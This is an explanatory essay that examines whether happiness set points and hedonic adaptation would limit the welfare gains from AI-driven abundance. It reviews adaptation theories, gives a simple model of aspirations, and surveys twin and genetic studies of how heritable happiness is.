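# Happiness set points and how far transformative AI could raise human welfare

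## The argument that abundance cannot make people lastingly happier

A happiness set point is the level of well-being to which a person tends to return after life gets better or worse. Psychologists who defend the idea attribute that level largely to genes and temperament. AI developers promise to vastly improve people's circumstances, but if people do have set points, better circumstances may do little for their happiness in the long run.

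In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson collects several AI leaders' promises of abundance. She credits Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, with the prospect that all of humanity could live better than people in the richest countries do now. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "radical abundance". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, foresees "no scarcity" and says "everyone can have whatever goods and services they want". Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026) reports that Musk gave more detail at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, describing a world where every good and service is cheap and available on request, and robots do the chores and care for the elderly.

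These are forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Stevenson adds that economists tend to be more sceptical about growth on that scale, though most accept that a new era of rapid development is possible. The set-point argument is that even if the wealth arrived and reached everybody, people would get used to it and end up about as happy as they were before.

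The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a version of this argument in *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good* (Oxford University Press, 2015). He was replying to earlier optimists such as the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who had promised "radical abundance" from nanotechnology. Agar thinks such optimists mistake how they would feel in the future for how people living then will feel. A person of today who woke up on a 23rd-century starship would be thrilled, but the crew grew up with starships and would find them ordinary. Agar calls this hedonic normalization. People make the same mistake about the past. A modern visitor to ancient Pompeii would be wretched among the dung and rotting vegetables that covered its streets, but that is little evidence of how the Pompeians felt.

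### The terms

Subjective well-being is how people say they feel and how they judge their own lives. Its evaluative side is life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life, which surveys usually record on a scale from 0 to 10. Its affective side is how often and how strongly a person has pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The two can differ. For example, someone with a new baby may have miserable nights and still rate their life highly. The OECD (2025) counts a third component, eudaimonia, which covers the sense that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful.

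Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the effect of a lasting change in circumstances on a person's well-being. Definitions differ on how much of the effect must fade. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define it as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good or bad circumstances, which leaves open how much of the effect remains. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* defines it as the process by which people return to their baseline, so partial fading would hardly qualify. The looser definition is better here because the amount of fading can only be determined by observation.

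The hedonic treadmill is the theory that people adapt so thoroughly to improved circumstances that they gain no lasting happiness from them. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the image in 1971. According to the theory, people judge each new thing against what they are used to, so only a constant supply of improvements keeps them feeling good. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter critical of the theory, illustrates it with a lottery winner who starts eating caviar for breakfast. The caviar is a delight at first, but once the winner is used to it, they are no happier than a person of the same temperament who eats cornflakes.

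The set point, or baseline, is the level to which the person returns.

### The premises

With these terms the argument has four premises:

1. After their circumstances change, people return to a personal baseline of happiness.
2. Genes and temperament fix that baseline.
3. What transformative AI supplies is better circumstances.
4. Human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, is mainly a matter of happiness.

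The conclusion is that even very great abundance would bring no large, lasting gain in welfare unless something changed minds themselves.

The argument rests mainly on the premise that people return to a baseline level of happiness. The premise that genes fix this baseline is also necessary, because wealth cannot change genes but could change upbringing. If upbringing fixed the baseline, adults who became wealthy would still drift back to their old level, but their children, who had grown up without want, might settle at a higher one, and abundance would then make people lastingly happier a generation late.

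The premise that AI supplies better circumstances limits the argument to benefits such as more goods, better housing and less drudgery. An AI system that designed a safe drug for low mood would supply a different kind of benefit, which the conclusion allows for with its "unless". The distinction is not sharp, however. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a paper in philosophical psychology, objects that social scientists have modelled adaptation too closely on the senses, as if people got used to wealth the way a nose gets used to a smell. It argues that judgement, coping strategies and features of a person's social and physical surroundings also play a part. If so, some changes in circumstances are also changes in how people adapt, and the argument cannot assume from the outset that the two are separate.

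Many people would reject the last premise, which turns a claim about happiness into a claim about welfare. The OECD treats subjective well-being as one component of well-being, alongside health, knowledge, safety and social connections. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, separates income, happiness, and meaning or purpose, and notes that they do not reliably rise together. A reader who thinks that health or knowledge makes a life better, whether or not it makes the person happier, can accept the rest of the argument and still expect AI to improve lives a great deal.

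The argument also risks equivocation, because "happiness" must mean the same thing in the premise about return and the premise about welfare. If cheerful moods drifted back to a baseline while life satisfaction stayed up, the argument would succeed if welfare consists of good moods but fail if it consists of being satisfied with one's life. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, propose that a person may have several set points, one for each component of well-being. On that view, the question of whether happiness returns to its baseline is too coarse.

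### Full return and partial return

The premise that people return to their baseline happiness has a strong version, in which they return all the way whatever has changed, and a weak version, in which they return part of the way and keep a small gain.

Diener and colleagues point out that if the strong version were true, a sick, friendless beggar would be as happy as a healthy billionaire with many friends. People under a cruel dictatorship would be as satisfied as citizens of a stable democracy, and neither public policy nor private effort could make people happier for long. They expect most people to find these consequences hard to believe, and they propose a weaker model in which baselines can move under some conditions and some people adapt much more than others.

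If people recover completely from any change, they also recover from losses, so losing one's occupation to a machine would hurt only for a while. Human Progress reports that Musk and Hassabis expect the search for meaning to be a harder problem than any technical or economic one, but if the strong version is right, that trouble would pass too. The strong version therefore supports indifference between good and bad futures more than it supports pessimism about the good ones. A pessimist who argues that gains fade but losses last needs the further claim that people adapt more fully to gains than to losses.

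The weak version of the argument, which claims only a partial return to the set point, is more plausible, but it leaves open how much of the gain lasts. Suppose abundance raises a woman's rating of her life from 6 out of 10 to 8. The return is partial whether three quarters of the rise fades and she ends at 6.5, or a tenth fades and she ends at 7.8. The lasting gain is the initial gain multiplied by the share that does not fade, so anyone who makes the weak argument needs to estimate both. Even a quarter of a very large gain may be worth having. A lasting gain of half a point is far less than the developers promise, but it would still be an enormous benefit if billions of people kept it for life.

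Agar holds the weak version of the argument. A reader of the essay asked why anyone in Pompeii would have wanted cleaner streets if everyone there had normalized to the filth. Agar replied that people who are used to poor conditions still mind them, but less than a newcomer would. On this view, technology does make things better, and the mistake is to overstate how much.

### Treadmill and set point

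Writers often treat the premise about return and the premise about genes as one. The hedonic treadmill is a process in which circumstances change, happiness moves, and then it moves back. Set-point theory, as the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen stated it in 1996, attributes a person's usual level of happiness mostly to genes. Brickman and Campbell's treadmill involved no genes, and it returned everybody to the same neutral point. Reductholism's *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, a blog essay written with AI assistance, draws this distinction in criticizing the philosopher David Pearce, who uses the argument to make a case for re-engineering the biology of mood. The essay points out that the common phrase "recalibrating the hedonic treadmill" should refer to the set point, since a treadmill is something one stops or slows down.

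Either claim could be true without the other. People could return to a baseline set by childhood or culture, and genes could account for most of the differences in happiness between people even if no one returned to a baseline. Height differences within a well-fed population are largely genetic, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller. Happiness might behave similarly, with genes explaining who is happier than whom while a lasting improvement in conditions made everyone happier. Lykken and Tellegen suggested that trying to be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller". That comparison fits an individual adult, but it fits a generation of children much less well, because better nutrition can make them taller.

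The argument concludes that better circumstances bring no lasting gain in happiness and that only a change in how minds work would help. The first claim follows if people adapt fully to their circumstances, whatever sets their baseline, while the second depends on what sets it. Evidence against full adaptation would therefore undercut the pessimism about wealth even if happiness turned out to be highly heritable. If genes turned out not to control the baseline, the pessimism would still hold for people alive today, but remedies other than drugs and gene editing would open up. Anyone who recommends drugs or gene editing has to show both that the baseline resists changes in circumstances and that it responds to biological changes.

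### What evidence bears on each premise

To test whether people return to a baseline level of happiness, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain why measuring happiness once is not enough. If lottery winners and other people are equally happy today, the winners may have become happier and then returned to their baseline, never become happier, or started out less happy. A good study measures people several times before and after the event and compares them with similar people who did not experience it, because happiness also changes with age. Diener and colleagues warn about a popular kind of evidence. When people in hard circumstances report more happiness than outsiders expect, this shows that the outsiders guessed badly, not that anyone adapted.

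Even a well-designed study of individuals tests something a little different from AI abundance. A lottery winner gets rich alone, whereas transformative AI might enrich the neighbours too. Brickman and Campbell thought comparison with other people especially powerful, so a shared gain might fade where a private one would last. Agar's starship crew poses another difficulty, since they never lived through a change they could adapt to. Records of whole countries over decades come closer to both cases, and Stevenson uses such data to argue that AI income would raise happiness if widely shared. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews several populations that already live with something like the predicted conditions, including people who came into sudden wealth and citizens of the Gulf states. All of this evidence consists of survey answers, so it is open to rescaling, a change in what people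 mean by the points of a happiness scale. A person whose life has improved may keep answering 7 because 7 now means something better to them.

Twin studies bear on the premise about genes because they estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences. Luhmann and Intelisano stress that this share depends on how varied people's surroundings are. When people live in similar conditions, genes account for a larger share of the differences between them, even if the genes have the same effect as elsewhere. A heritability estimate therefore describes the range of conditions that existed when researchers made it, and transformative AI would by definition take people outside that range.

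Evidence that happiness is stable over time is harder to interpret, because stability can mean two things. If the happier of two sisters at thirty is still the happier one at fifty, their rank order is stable, which fits the idea of personal set points. But both sisters might have become much happier in the meantime. Only a stable average level is evidence against lasting gains, so a finding that people keep their places in the ranking does not test the hedonic treadmill.

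Medical research provides evidence on whether anything can change a person's happiness baseline directly, and therefore on whether AI could benefit people only by improving their circumstances. The premise that welfare is mainly happiness is a philosophical claim that surveys cannot establish, but they can show how much the argument depends on it by measuring whether meaning, health and the other things people value rise and fall with happiness.

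## Theories of why happiness returns to a baseline

Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could return a person's happiness to its earlier level after their circumstances change. According to some of these theories, the gain in happiness from a permanent improvement disappears, however large the improvement. According to others, the gain lasts for people who were badly off to begin with, or for as long as life keeps getting better.

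### Judging things against what one is used to

The oldest of these mechanisms comes from the psychologist Harry Helson's work on how people see colours. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces how the idea spread through psychology and eventually into economics. Helson proposed that people compare each new stimulus with an adaptation level, the level that produces no response. A box feels heavy if it weighs more than this level and light if it weighs less. The level is an average of what the person has experienced before, so someone who takes a job lifting heavy boxes will eventually find that the boxes they lifted before feel light.

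Helson thought that the same held for pleasure. A higher income would then be pleasant only until the average caught up with it. If every past year counted equally, a person who became rich after forty years on a modest income would need another forty years to lose half the pleasure. Frederick and Loewenstein object that recent experience surely counts for more, and they describe a common alternative in which the adaptation level moves a fixed share of the way towards the latest stimulus in each period. For example, a salesman who is used to selling three encyclopaedias a day, and whose adaptation level closes half the gap each day, is pleased when he sells five on Tuesday. On Wednesday he sells twelve, which raises his adaptation level, so he is disappointed when he sells five again on Friday. If he goes on selling five, the disappointment halves every day.

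Brickman and Campbell's hedonic treadmill theory applies Helson's idea to whole lives, and adds that people also compare their pay with their co-workers' and each part of their life with the rest. Luhmann and Intelisano quote some of the theory's stranger conclusions, including that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything afterwards would seem good by comparison.

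Most people report being happier than neutral, which contradicts the treadmill theory's prediction that everyone returns to neutral. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a fixed amount to the theory's formula to represent how good or bad an experience is in itself, since some experiences, such as eating pizza, are pleasant without any comparison. Abundance would then give people a lasting gain of that fixed amount when it brought them new kinds of good things, but not when it brought more of what they already had. They point out that even with this change, an excellent enough pizza would raise the adaptation level so far that an average one became unpleasant.

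### Feelings that arouse their opposites

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) proposes that the nervous system works to return feeling to a fixed neutral point, whereas in Helson's theory the neutral point moves. An event arouses a feeling, called the *a* process, which in turn arouses an opposing *b* process. The person feels the difference between the two. The *b* process starts late, builds slowly and dies away slowly, so joy peaks early, sinks to a steady level and gives way to an unpleasant feeling when its cause disappears. Repetition strengthens the *b* process and leaves the *a* process about the same.

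Their clearest evidence comes from dogs that received electric shocks. During the first shocks, some dogs' heart rates rose by 150 beats a minute. When a shock stopped, the rate often fell to 20 to 30 beats below normal, then recovered within about a minute. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the heart rate, but the rate sometimes fell by more than 50 beats afterwards and took up to five minutes to recover. Parachutists show a similar pattern. Novices are often terrified during the jump and stunned after it, while experienced jumpers are only tense beforehand and then exhilarated, sometimes for hours.

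The theory predicts that the pleasure from a permanent improvement settles close to the baseline and that losing the improvement then hurts badly. Solomon and Corbit compare opiate users with long-married couples, whose ecstasy has given way to contentment and who grieve when separated. On this view, abundance would leave people dependent on it without making them much happier. However, most of the evidence comes from stimuli that start and stop, like shocks and drug doses, so it is weak evidence about a higher standard of living that continues for decades.

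### Personality and the protected range

None of this explains why some people are happier than others year after year. Headey and Wearing (1989), in *Personality, Life Events, and Subjective Well-Being*, looked for an explanation in personality. They interviewed an Australian panel four times between 1981 and 1987, starting with 942 people, of whom 649 remained at the end. They found that stable traits such as extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) predisposed people to a typical level of well-being and a typical pattern of good and bad events. Events still affected well-being beyond the effect of personality.

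According to dynamic equilibrium theory, happiness changes only when events depart from a person's usual pattern. A promotion does little for someone to whom good things happen all the time and more for someone who rarely has any luck, but personality eventually returns both events and happiness to normal. That seems plausible for friendships and quarrels, which people partly bring about themselves. It is much less plausible for hunger or infectious disease, which a rich society could eliminate for everyone, whatever their temperament.

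The theory also has trouble explaining recovery. Cummins, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A demonstration of set-points for subjective wellbeing*, ask what would restore a highly neurotic person's happiness after a misfortune, given that their personality exposes them to more misfortune. Headey (2006), in *Subjective Well-Being*, concluded that the theory needed revising because four national panel surveys showed that the set points of a minority of people change substantially.

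Cummins and colleagues defend fixed set points by comparing mood to body temperature. They propose that each person has a genetically determined level of mild contentment and that the mind keeps mood within a range around it through habituation, self-esteem, optimism and a sense of control, a process they call homeostasis. Prolonged cold can overwhelm the body's defences and lower its temperature, but the set point stays at 37°C, and the temperature recovers once the person is warm. Similarly, severe hardship can keep people below their range without changing their set point.

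If this theory is right, a permanent improvement in circumstances brings no lasting gain in happiness to people who are already comfortable, because the system resists upward movement too. People whom hardship has pushed below their range rise back into it and stay there as long as the hardship stays away. Abundance could therefore do a great deal for people in severe poverty but almost nothing for the comfortable.

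To test the theory, Cummins and colleagues took ten years of life-satisfaction answers from 7,356 Australians, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They grouped people by average score, then repeatedly discarded answers more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the group's mean until no such answers remained. Within each group averaging between 71 and 90, the remaining answers varied by a similar, small amount. The researchers took this as a sign of set points, each surrounded by a normal range 18 to 20 points wide.

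This is weak evidence. The procedure discards outlying answers as failures of homeostasis, so it partly assumes what the researchers set out to show. They also argue that a change in reported well-being cannot count against a fixed set point, since it may only mean that circumstances have overwhelmed the system. By that reasoning, even a twenty-year change in someone's happiness would not contradict the theory. The theory would be undermined, though, if comfortable people often kept large gains, or if people failed to recover after a hardship had really ended.

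Luhmann and Intelisano point out that Headey's studies mostly measure life satisfaction, while Cummins's theory is mainly about mood. Headey and Cummins could both be right, since life satisfaction and mood may behave differently.

### Slowing adaptation down

The psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky hold that people can slow adaptation. In *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences*, Lyubomirsky (2011) notes that the pleasure of a new sports car and the distress of a painful diagnosis both fade with time. In the model she developed with Sheldon, a pay rise affects happiness through the events it makes possible, such as dinners in good restaurants. Each dinner gives a little less pleasure than the one before, and the diner comes to expect that standard, so ordinary restaurants start to disappoint.

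Variety and appreciation slow both processes. Someone who spends the whole rise on restaurants will get used to it faster than someone who spends it on many different things, but more slowly if they savour each dinner than if they take it for granted. Luhmann and Intelisano report that a short study by Sheldon and Lyubomirsky gave the model initial support. ISSEP's *Bored?*, a review of laboratory work on repeated experiences, similarly suggests that people can resist adaptation by thinking differently about something they already have. This evidence doesn't establish that the effect lasts for decades. Lyubomirsky's model implies that the same wealth could produce quite different amounts of happiness, depending on how people use it. AI could supply plenty of variety, but appreciation may be harder when good things are always available and cost nothing.

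### The evolutionary argument

Evolution may have favored a return to baseline happiness because adaptation is useful. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that it protects the body from the damage that long periods of fear or stress can do, and that it keeps people sensitive to changes from their current situation, so that they put effort where it can still do some good. They imagine a man newly imprisoned in a seven-foot cell. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Once he is used to prison, he feels less wretched, and the two extra feet matter enough to him that he will work to get them.

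The economists Rayo and Becker (2007) model this mathematically in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*. They treat evolution as an employer that motivates a worker, the individual, with happiness instead of wages. In their example, a hunter-gatherer chooses how to look for fruit, and the amount she finds depends on her choice and on luck. Her happiness depends on how much she finds, and she picks the option with the highest expected happiness. They assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain can produce only so much reward, and that she cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness is too similar.

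Suppose she can distinguish 100 levels of happiness. If those levels had to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, each would span ten pieces, and she might not notice that one valley yields 52 and another 58. If they covered only 50 to 60, the difference would be obvious. Evolution therefore does best to concentrate the whole range of feeling around the harvest she can realistically expect. Rayo and Becker prove that, in the limit as she can distinguish ever finer differences in happiness, the best design is a single step, with maximum happiness if she does at least as well as her best choice would lead one to expect and minimum happiness if she does worse.

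The harvest a farmer needs to be happy has to change when her prospects change. If good fortune tends to persist, last year's harvest is the best guide to this year's, so it becomes her benchmark and she gets used to success. If good weather helps everybody, her neighbours' harvests show how much of her own was due to the weather, so she compares herself with them. When both conditions hold, she is happy if her harvest improves on last year's by more than her neighbours' harvests do. Only unexpected luck affects her happiness, and on average she is equally happy in every period, however rich she has become.

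This theory is about as pessimistic as a theory can be about the benefits of abundance, because growth that everyone shared and expected would add nothing to happiness. But it is a proof about an ideal design, and evolution may have produced something else. Rayo and Becker say that their approach matters only to the extent that adaptations from hunter-gatherer life survive in people today. They also find that the step becomes a smooth curve if extreme feelings strain the body, so the all-or-nothing happiness in the main result partly reflects simplifying assumptions.

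A larger problem is that natural selection does not always favour feelings that fade. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, hold that it shaped emotions solely to make people behave in ways that raise their reproductive success relative to others. An animal that got used to hunger would starve, so hunger must last until the animal eats. Frederick and Loewenstein's own reasoning suggests that feelings should fade when nothing more can be done and persist when action would help, so people should adapt completely to some circumstances and hardly at all to others. This fits the long-running studies reported by Luhmann and Intelisano, in which people adapt to marriage within a few years but often not to unemployment. Dézèque (2022), in *The influence of evolution on subjective well-being*, also starts from evolution and argues against a treadmill that would make the pursuit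 of wealth a mistake. The evolutionary argument explains why some adaptation is likely, but it does not predict how much.

### A simple model of aspirations

A small model makes it easier to see what these theories imply for a growing economy. Let

h = s + β(c − a)

where h is happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, s is the person's set point, c is the natural logarithm of their income, and a is the income they aspire to, also in logarithms. Using logarithms means that each doubling of income counts the same. The number β says how many points of happiness a gap of one unit between income and aspirations is worth. Each year aspirations close a fraction λ of the gap, which is the rule that governed the encyclopaedia salesman.

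If log income rises once by D and then stays constant, the gap is D at first and (1 − λ)ᵗD after t years, so it shrinks towards zero. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, doubling someone's income raises their happiness by 0.69 points in the year it happens, 0.35 the next year and about 0.02 after five years. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 4.6 points at first but only 0.14 after five years.

Suppose that income grows steadily by g a year, again in logarithms. Each year, growth adds g to the gap and rising aspirations remove λ times the gap. The gap therefore settles at g/λ, and happiness stays βg/λ above the set point for as long as growth continues. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, growth of 2% a year sustains a gain of 0.04 points, and growth of 30% a year sustains 0.52. These values of β and λ are illustrative, not measured, and if λ were 0.1 the gain from 30% growth would be 2.6 points.

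In this model, happiness depends on how fast income grows rather than how high it is. A population whose income grew by 30% a year would be nearly fourteen times as rich after a decade, but hardly any happier than after five years. If growth then slowed to 2%, happiness would fall even though people were richer than ever. Keeping the gain would require 30% growth indefinitely, and after fifty years of that, incomes would be about half a million times their starting level.

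The model may overstate even the gain from growth, because it assumes that people look only backwards. If they came to expect growth of g and raised their aspirations by that much each year in advance, the gap would close completely, as in Rayo and Becker's theory. Frederick and Loewenstein report estimates by the economist Bernard van Praag, based on British data, of how the income people regard as adequate depends on their own income over time. The estimates put a weight of 0.75 on the current year's income, 0.16 on last year's and 0.09 on next year's, so 30% growth would sustain a gap of only about 0.02. This figure bears more on how fast aspirations rise than on how happy people are, because having an adequate income is not the same as being happy. Comparison with neighbours who were also getting richer would shrink the gain further.

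Frederick and Loewenstein cite a proposal that people adapt faster to gains than to losses, which would mean a larger λ for gains. Someone whose income doubled and later halved would then enjoy the rise briefly and regret the fall for longer, and could be less happy overall than if their income had never changed.

All of this assumes that people adapt completely in the end. To drop that assumption, let κ be the share of any gain that people eventually get used to, and let c₀ be the logarithm of their income at the start:

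h = s + β[(c − c₀) − κ(a − c₀)]

If κ = 1, this is the same as the first formula. If κ is smaller, the effect of a one-off gain of D fades to β(1 − κ)D and stays there. The table shows both cases for ten years of growth followed by ten years of constant income, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5 as before.

| Illustration | 2% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Income after ten years, as a multiple of the start | 1.2 | 13.8 |
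| Full adaptation (κ = 1): gain in year ten | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Full adaptation: gain ten years after growth stops | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters adaptation (κ = 0.75): gain in year ten | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| Three-quarters adaptation: gain ten years after growth stops | 0.05 | 0.66 |

When adaptation is incomplete, happiness depends on the level of income as well as its growth. People in the last two rows get used to three quarters of what they gain, but a decade of 30% growth still leaves them permanently 0.66 points happier. People who adapt fully gain less than that even during the boom. The theories do not give a value for κ, which may well differ between a bigger house and an end to chronic pain.

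## Twin and genetic studies of happiness

In the model of aspirations, s is a person's set point, which the model takes as given. Set-point theorists attribute it mostly to genes, mainly on the evidence of twin studies. That evidence is good, but it explains why some people are happier than others, whereas the argument about abundance concerns how happy people could be on average.

### How researchers estimate heritability from twins

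Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and share practically all their DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genetic variants that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are much more alike in happiness than fraternal twins, genes are the obvious explanation.

To put a number on this, researchers divide the variance of happiness (the square of its standard deviation) into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genes. C is the share that goes with the shared environment, which means everything apart from genes that makes twins alike, such as their parents' income. E covers whatever makes twins differ, including an illness that only one of them catches and errors in measuring happiness. Identical twins resemble each other because of all of A and all of C,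 and fraternal twins because of half of A and all of C:

r_identical = A + C

r_fraternal = ½A + C

Here r is the correlation between the twins' scores. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, so the heritability is

A = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

The same equations give C = 2r_fraternal − r_identical and E = 1 − r_identical. *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) analysed answers about life satisfaction from roughly 3,700 identical and 8,100 fraternal pairs of Finnish twins. The correlations were 0.30 and 0.15, which gives a heritability of 30%, with 0% for shared environment (C) and 70% for everything else (E). The 30% describes differences among these twins, so it would make no sense to credit 30% of any one twin's satisfaction to genes.

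The most disputed assumption behind the formula is that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' surroundings in ways that affect happiness. If teachers treat identical twins more alike, or if identical twins stay closer as adults and share each other's troubles, the formula counts some of the environment's effect as genetic. Another assumption is that spouses do not resemble each other in the relevant genes. If cheerful people tend to marry cheerful people, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variants, and the formula understates heritability. The 2025 preprint of *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates*, a large study of the genetics of personality, reports very little matching of spouses on personality in recent history, which suggests that this bias is minor.

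The formula also assumes that the effects of genes add up. If happiness instead depends on particular combinations of variants, which identical twins share in full but fraternal twins rarely do, doubling the difference between the correlations overestimates heritability. The most famous twin study of happiness had this problem.

### The Minnesota twins

Lykken and Tellegen (1996), in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, used birth records to find several thousand middle-aged twins and gave them the Well-Being scale of a personality questionnaire. The scale asks about traits such as optimism and a happy disposition, so it measures something closer to temperament than to a judgement of one's circumstances. This probably raises the heritability estimate.

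Bartels's table of the results lists a correlation of 0.44 for 647 identical pairs raised together and 0.52 for 75 identical pairs raised apart. Twins raised apart did not share a home, so their correlation is itself an estimate of heritability, and it partly answers the worry about similar treatment, though 75 pairs is a small sample. Lykken and Tellegen put the share of the variance associated with genes at 44% to 52%.

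Fraternal twins were hardly alike, with a correlation of 0.08 for pairs who grew up together and −0.02 for the 36 pairs who grew up apart. With correlations of 0.44 for identical twins and 0.08 for fraternal twins, the formula gives a heritability of 72% and a shared-environment contribution of −28%, which is impossible. In *How Can Educated People Continue to Be Radical Environmentalists?*, Lykken (1998) explained the pattern by calling happiness "emergenic", meaning that it depends on a configuration of genes that relatives seldom share in full. He compared it to the speed of the racehorse Secretariat, who sired more than 400 foals with carefully chosen mares. Lykken thought none of the foals could have kept up with their sire. Most later studies have found fraternal twins roughly half as alike as identical twins, so the Minnesota result is extreme. Still, Bartels lists five studies that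 included other relatives or twins raised apart and found effects of gene combinations.

Lykken and Tellegen's best-known estimate is that the heritability of the stable part of happiness approaches 80%. They based it on retests of smaller groups of twins after 4.5 and 10 years. A score on any one day mixes a person's usual level with passing moods and careless answers. The correlation between people's scores today and their own scores ten years ago shows how much of a score is stable. The correlation between their scores today and their identical twins' scores ten years ago shows how much of that stable part the twins share. If the first correlation is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, then 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of the stable variance is associated with genes. Genes would still account for only 40% of the variance in scores on any one day, so the 80% and 44–52% figures largely describe the same finding.

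Lykken sometimes made a stronger claim. In an essay for Times Higher Education, he concluded that the set point is nearly 100% heritable because, among 130 identical pairs tested nine years apart, one twin's earlier score predicted the other's later score as well as the other's own earlier score did. With 130 pairs, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction, so these data can't distinguish 80% heritability from 100%.

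In the 1996 paper, social status, education, family income, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the variance in well-being. This is some evidence that abundance would do little to raise happiness, but it covers only the income differences among middle-aged people born in one American state.

### Lykken's retreat

Lykken and Tellegen's remark that trying to be happier may be as futile as trying to be taller became the slogan of set-point theory. Within two years, in a 1998 talk, Lykken called it an error and said he had to write a book to make up for it. He called the comparison "mistaken" in *Happiness* (2001), a debate with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Time's 2005 article *The New Science of Happiness* quotes him calling it "a dumb statement" and adding that people can change their happiness widely, up or down.

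Lykken did not withdraw the estimates. He argued that genes mostly affect the mind indirectly, by influencing which experiences people seek and how others treat them. Parents, for example, treat a fretful baby differently from one who smiles and coos. He wrote of a "genetic steersman" who sets a person's course unless the person overrules him. On this view, heritability measures what happens when people follow their inclinations, so even if it is high, people who do something else could still become much happier.

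This retreat gives only limited support to optimism about AI. In the essay for Times Higher Education, Lykken still held that the effects of even very good and very bad events disappear within six months, and that income barely matters. He thought people could become happier by changing how they live, and he named doing something useful and doing it well as the most dependable source of well-being. On that view, an abundance that left people with nothing useful to do could make them less happy.

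### What later twin studies found

Bartels collected 30 studies of twins and their families, which gave 70 estimates of heritability ranging from 0 to 64%. To get a more reliable figure, she used only samples that did not overlap and weighted each by its size. This gave a heritability of 36% for well-being in general (ten studies, 55,974 people) and 32% for life satisfaction (nine samples, 47,750 people). An earlier analysis by Ragnhild Nes and Espen Røysamb pooled 13 studies of more than 30,000 twins from seven countries and found 40%. The gap between 36% and 40% reflects different rules about which studies to include and is too small to matter here.

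Some of the spread comes from chance. The estimate of zero comes from a group of Swedish twins with an average age of 51, while the estimate for an older group in the same study, with an average age of 72, was 48%. Both groups were small, and Bartels found that estimates vary less as samples grow. But chance does not explain all of the spread, because her pooled figure for well-being falls inside the margin of error of only half of the estimates she combined. This is partly because researchers had measured quite different things under the same name. Røysamb, Nes and colleagues (2018), in *Genetics, personality and wellbeing*, conclude that well-being has no fixed heritability, since the figure varies with culture, age and the kind of well-being.

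Living conditions may also affect heritability. One American study that Bartels reviews found higher heritability among people with better finances, mainly because non-genetic factors caused less variation in their life satisfaction. A Norwegian study estimated heritability at 51% for single men and 54% for single women, against 41% and 39% for married men and women. If the American pattern holds elsewhere, happiness could become more heritable as a society gets richer, even if the effects of genes stayed the same.

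Twin studies are also the best evidence on whether upbringing fixes the baseline. If it does, abundance could still make people happier, but only a generation later. Most of the studies find that growing up in the same family makes twins almost no more alike in happiness than their genes alone would. This is weaker evidence against an effect of upbringing than it appears. Small effects of a shared family are hard to detect, and two large studies that included parents and other relatives as well as twins did find some. More importantly, nearly all the families lived in Western Europe or North America, so the results don't show how growing up in conditions outside that range would affect happiness.

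Røysamb and colleagues report that later studies put the heritability of the stable part of well-being between 70% and 90%, while changes in well-being come mainly from the environment. In *Living happily ever after*, de Vries, Middeldorp and Bartels (2026) studied Dutch twins and their relatives who had answered at least four surveys over 8 to 20 years. They estimated the heritability of keeping good mental health throughout at 46% to 61%, depending on whether they defined good mental health as the absence of mental health problems, of low life satisfaction, or of both.

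Temperament explains much of the genetic influence on life satisfaction. Røysamb and colleagues gave a detailed personality questionnaire to 1,516 Norwegian twins aged 50 to 65 and found that life satisfaction was 31% heritable. About two thirds of that heritability came from genetic influences that also affect personality, above all tendencies towards anxiety, low mood, cheerfulness and being active. The rest was specific to life satisfaction. The "genes and temperament" that set-point theorists cite are therefore overlapping causes, and together they leave most of the variation in life satisfaction unexplained.

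### Looking for the genes

Twin studies infer the effect of genes without examining DNA, whereas genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of common genetic variants, one at a time, to see whether the people who carry each one are slightly happier or less happy on average. Each effect is tiny, so these studies need enormous samples. Baselmans, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate genome-wide analyses of the well-being spectrum*, combined about 2.4 million observations of life satisfaction, positive feelings, neuroticism and depressive symptoms and found 304 independent signals. According to Bartels, van de Weijer and colleagues (2026), in *Epigenome-wide association study meta-analysis of wellbeing*, these signals jointly explain about 1% of the differences between people.

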